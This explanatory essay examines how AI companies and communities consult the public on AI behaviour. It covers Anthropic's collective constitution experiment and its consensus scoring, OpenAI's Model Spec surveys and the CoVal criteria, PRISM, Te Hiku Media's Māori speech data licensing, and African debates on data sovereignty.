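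The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants submitted another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they considered a statement that AI should report illegal activity irrelevant because the chatbot had no way to do so. An AI agent with access to email could, so that statement would be harder to dismiss today.

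To choose among the 275, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups, A and B, with similar voting patterns. They then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus" (GAC) by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree:

$$\text{GAC} = P(\text{agree} \mid A) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B)$$

Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. Three invented statements would score as follows:

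| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of both groups agree | 88% | 85% | 87% | 0.75 |
| Half of group B objects | 95% | 50% | 82% | 0.48 |
| A minority of 30 people, all in group A, objects | 96% | 100% | 97% | 0.96 |

In practice a statement needed a score of about 0.72. The second statement fails even though 82% of people accept it, so the formula stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one. But the third passes easily, although every member of the minority rejects it. The formula protects only the groups the software detects, and it detected two among a thousand people. The ten or twenty Native Americans we might expect in a sample this size could all have rejected a statement without making it fail.

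The researchers selected the 95 highest-scoring public statements to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution. They then merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

### What changed in the model

The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality, clear answers and accessibility for disabled people, and it described good behaviour more often than bad.

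Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model with the public's principles gave fewer stereotyped answers in all nine categories of a standard bias test, including nationality, religion and disability. The two models did about equally well on maths and language tests. In their abstract, Huang and colleagues also call the models equivalent on harmlessness, but human raters slightly preferred the one with Anthropic's principles. Its lead of 22 Elo points means it would win about 53% of comparisons.

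The model trained on the public's principles was also slightly worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, whether conservative or liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. Counting this as a failure would be odd, since the participants asked for impartiality and may not want a chatbot to share their politics.

Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well the model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Anthropic was free to reject the whole list, but when it released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

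Having a thousand Americans write the principles instead of a few Anthropic employees reduces authorship bias within the United States, but it gives no say to a user in Riyadh. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' principles are unlikely to reflect the views of other populations.

### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with about a third of the participants living in the United States. Participants could explain their answers in their own language, but all had to be able to read English.

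OpenAI selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and participants, who did not read the Spec, ranked four possible answers to each. An AI system then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the Spec than it seems, because OpenAI had already trained the system on data about human preferences. Its rankings might have matched people's even if the Spec had been different. The overall average also doesn't show whether Kenyans agreed with the system as often as Americans did.

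The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's researchers turned them into proposed changes to the Spec, sometimes by hand and sometimes with an AI system. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI warned that it was less likely to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

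OpenAI had a reasonable case for making the final decision itself. Participants judged individual answers, so someone who approved of an erotic story did not have to consider how a general rule allowing such stories might affect children. But OpenAI could also have asked participants about the effects of such a rule.

The Spec has changed since then, but OpenAI still decides what goes into it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*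 and found that the absolute limits were unchanged and the order of authority was fundamentally the same.

OpenAI's Model Spec update adds a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could help a user whose customs differ from California's, but it could also cause trouble when a father and daughter disagree about which norms are relevant.

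### How a summary can lose a minority view

OpenAI's participants also rated and wrote criteria for good answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents these criteria in two versions. The full version has about 15 per prompt, some of which conflict. The short version keeps up to four that are popular and compatible with each other, and *CoVal* acknowledges that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

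One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. The full list of criteria includes giving Islamic context to explain why people there accept the practice, but also avoiding moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The short list includes a neutral tone, evidence, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, but not the Islamic context. An answer that met the short list might still be good, but it could leave out what a Senegalese Muslim would consider the main point.

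The survey's design made such losses more likely. On Polis, people could vote on one another's statements, but OpenAI's participants never saw the criteria others had added, so only the person who added a criterion rated it. When Hitzig and colleagues used the full version to score answers, they multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters therefore counted twice as much as one with the same average rating but a single rater.

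The short version predicted the participants' combined rankings as well as the full version, getting 76% of comparisons right compared with the full version's 75%. But this can't show whether the short version lost anything important to a minority, because the combined ranking is an average. Both versions predicted individual participants' choices only a little over 60% of the time.

### PRISM and the Global Dialogues

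Independent researchers have consulted people in more countries. PRISM is a dataset of responses from 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Participants talked to language models, largely about subjects they chose, and rated the replies. Each participant also described in a few sentences how they thought AI should behave.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses those descriptions. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, and fewer than a quarter mentioned any other single value. Participants also meant different things by truthfulness, with some wanting sources, some expert opinion, and others a model that gives unpopular views. Some asked for safety restrictions and others asked for none. Many distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which a company would miss if it only asked people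 to choose between two answers.

The 49% figure may understate how many people care about truth, because the descriptions averaged 40 words and people probably wrote down whatever came to mind first. Two researchers independently sorted a sample of the descriptions and agreed only moderately about which values they contained. The differences in what people meant by "truthfulness" are more informative than the percentages, because a company could promise it to all of these people and still not give many of them what they meant.

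The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys in which people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and respond to one another's answers. A project that *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* calls the Global AI Dialogues found a similar problem with shared words. People in several countries wanted AI in education to be accessible, but by this Nigerians meant good-quality answers, while Japanese and German participants meant personalisation.

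In both PRISM and the Global Dialogues, the organisers choose the main questions, and no AI company has to act on the answers. The organisers' independence is still useful, because a company can't easily steer the surveys away from subjects it would prefer to avoid.

### Te Hiku Media and Māori speech

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five iwi, or tribes. *Teaching the machines to speak* (Harley, 2025) traces its AI work to a 2013 meeting where elders decided to use new technology to keep their language alive. By 2017 its staff had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive.

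To train a speech recognition system that could do the transcription, Te Hiku needed recordings that matched known text, so it asked Māori speakers to read phrases aloud. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days, and that the first system was 86% accurate.

Te Hiku and Dragonfly Data Science, a New Zealand company, turned the system into an online transcription tool called Kaituhi. Te Hiku then developed a synthetic Māori voice and began Papa Reo, a seven-year project to help small language communities build their own tools from limited data. The New Zealand government put $13 million into Papa Reo, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*.

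Te Hiku Media shares its tools under terms that draw on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori idea of guardianship. Under its *Kaitiakitanga License*, people or organisations that submit a recording remain its guardians. They may let Te Hiku use it to improve Papa Reo if they think this fits *tikanga*, or Māori custom.

Te Hiku has accepted similar limits on other people's recordings. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists the terms on which RNZ, the public broadcaster, shared material from its archive. RNZ shared only recordings it had already broadcast, nobody could make money from access to them, and Te Hiku could reuse them only as agreed. The terms also included a review of how well the tools handled dialects and names that people no longer use. OpenAI's participants had no comparable way to check what the company did with their answers.

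This approach fits the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published in 2019. CARE stands for:

- Collective benefit: indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- Authority to control: they should govern that data themselves.
- Responsibility: those who use the data should show how it supports the people it came from.
- Ethics: indigenous peoples' rights and well-being should come first at every stage.

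The CARE principles respond to an earlier set called FAIR, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A Māori archive could meet all four and still allow a foreign company to build a Māori voice assistant and sell it back to Māori. Supporters of data sovereignty, the view that a people should govern data about themselves, want to prevent this. The CARE principles are not law, so a community still needs a licence, a contract or physical control of the data to enforce them.

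The work was still growing in 2026, but its funding was less secure. *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (Eley, 2026) reports on a separate voice project. New Zealand's business and innovation ministry, MBIE, lists a Te Hiku project to analyse Māori and English material for climate research.

Te Hiku's licence protects its recordings, but Te Hiku still needs money to pay the people who look after them. Te Māngai Pāho, the public agency that funds Māori broadcasting, has awarded up to $850,000 for Te Hiku's work and a shared news service, but it expected to lose $16 million in 2026/27, about a quarter of its total funding. In May the government promised Māori broadcasting $48 million over four years, according to the New Zealand Government's *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori* (2026). That averages $12 million a year, so it may replace much of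 the lost money.

### What each approach can enforce

| | Consultation by an AI company | Control by Te Hiku |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Potentially everyone who uses the company's models | Mainly Māori speakers, with tools planned for other small languages |
| Cost | About 1,000 participants per project, plus staff time | $13 million of public money for Papa Reo alone |
| Binding force | None, because the company decides | Licences and contracts covering particular recordings |
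| Minorities within the group | Depends on how researchers select and combine answers | Depends on who acts as guardian |

Consultation is cheap enough for a company to repeat in many countries. The public's constitution changed how a model behaved, and OpenAI adopted some of the proposals from its survey. This evidence doesn't fully support the objection that consultation lets a company look democratic while doing what it had already planned. But neither company gave participants a vote on the final decision, whereas the American anti-poverty programme of the 1960s did so by reserving board seats for the poor.

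A company could make consultation more binding without giving participants a veto. It could promise in advance to explain every rejected proposal, and ask participants whether the final wording matches what they meant. It could also report the results separately for small groups, as long as this didn't identify anyone. It would still have to decide how much weight to give those groups, which is the same problem companies face when labellers disagree about harm.

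Māori control of data has more force than public input, but it doesn't extend to models built elsewhere. OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, its speech recognition system, listed more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio from the internet in the training data, over four times as much as Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. OpenAI's software labelled the language of each recording, sometimes wrongly, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, Te Hiku's licence could not stop a company from using Māori speech that other people had put online.

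Māori control of data also does not automatically protect everyone within the community. Te Hiku's licence makes whoever submits a recording its guardian, who may not be the speaker. An archive might submit an interview with someone who died decades ago, and the speaker's grandchildren might disagree about its use. Relational accounts of consent have the same difficulty when a family disagrees. An archive could reduce the problem by letting speakers and their relatives object to particular uses, and by appointing guardians from more than one iwi or generation.

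### Data without computers or money

African researchers have been debating how much control of data can achieve by itself. In *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape*, Nigatu (2026) describes a workshop on the subject at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African AI conference. Nigatu concludes that efforts at "sovereignty" mostly target data, while the problems extend to computing power, storage, funding, policy and who earns money from the results.

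Suppose a group of Tigrinya speakers collects thousands of hours of speech and licenses it as carefully as Te Hiku does. If the group can't afford the computers to train a model, it needs a company or donor that can. It can refuse bad terms, but then it won't have a model. Controlling the data gives the group some bargaining power, but less if the other side can get similar data elsewhere, as OpenAI did with Māori speech.

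Some of the workshop's participants gave priority to private investment and rapid growth, while others preferred slower, community-directed growth. Several cited China and India as countries that had gained some technological independence, partly through government investment. Panellists replied that some of those countries' projects had harmed local people and the environment. Participants also wanted African businesses and investors to provide more of the funding, most of which comes from the West.

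Nigatu argues that adding African languages to a large dataset is "borderline theatrical" if their speakers gain no social, political or economic power. That seems too harsh if the dataset would stop a clinic's software from mistranslating "antibiotics" as "insecticides", since a patient benefits from a correct translation whoever owns the model. But the clinic would still depend on a distant company to maintain the software and keep it affordable.

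Harley reports that Te Hiku's chief executive has proposed a network of small computing centres that indigenous communities would own and run on renewable energy. These could process recordings locally and create skilled jobs, and they might be enough for speech recognition in one language. They would be far too small to train a rival to the largest chatbots, so the communities would still have reason to take part in AI companies' consultations.
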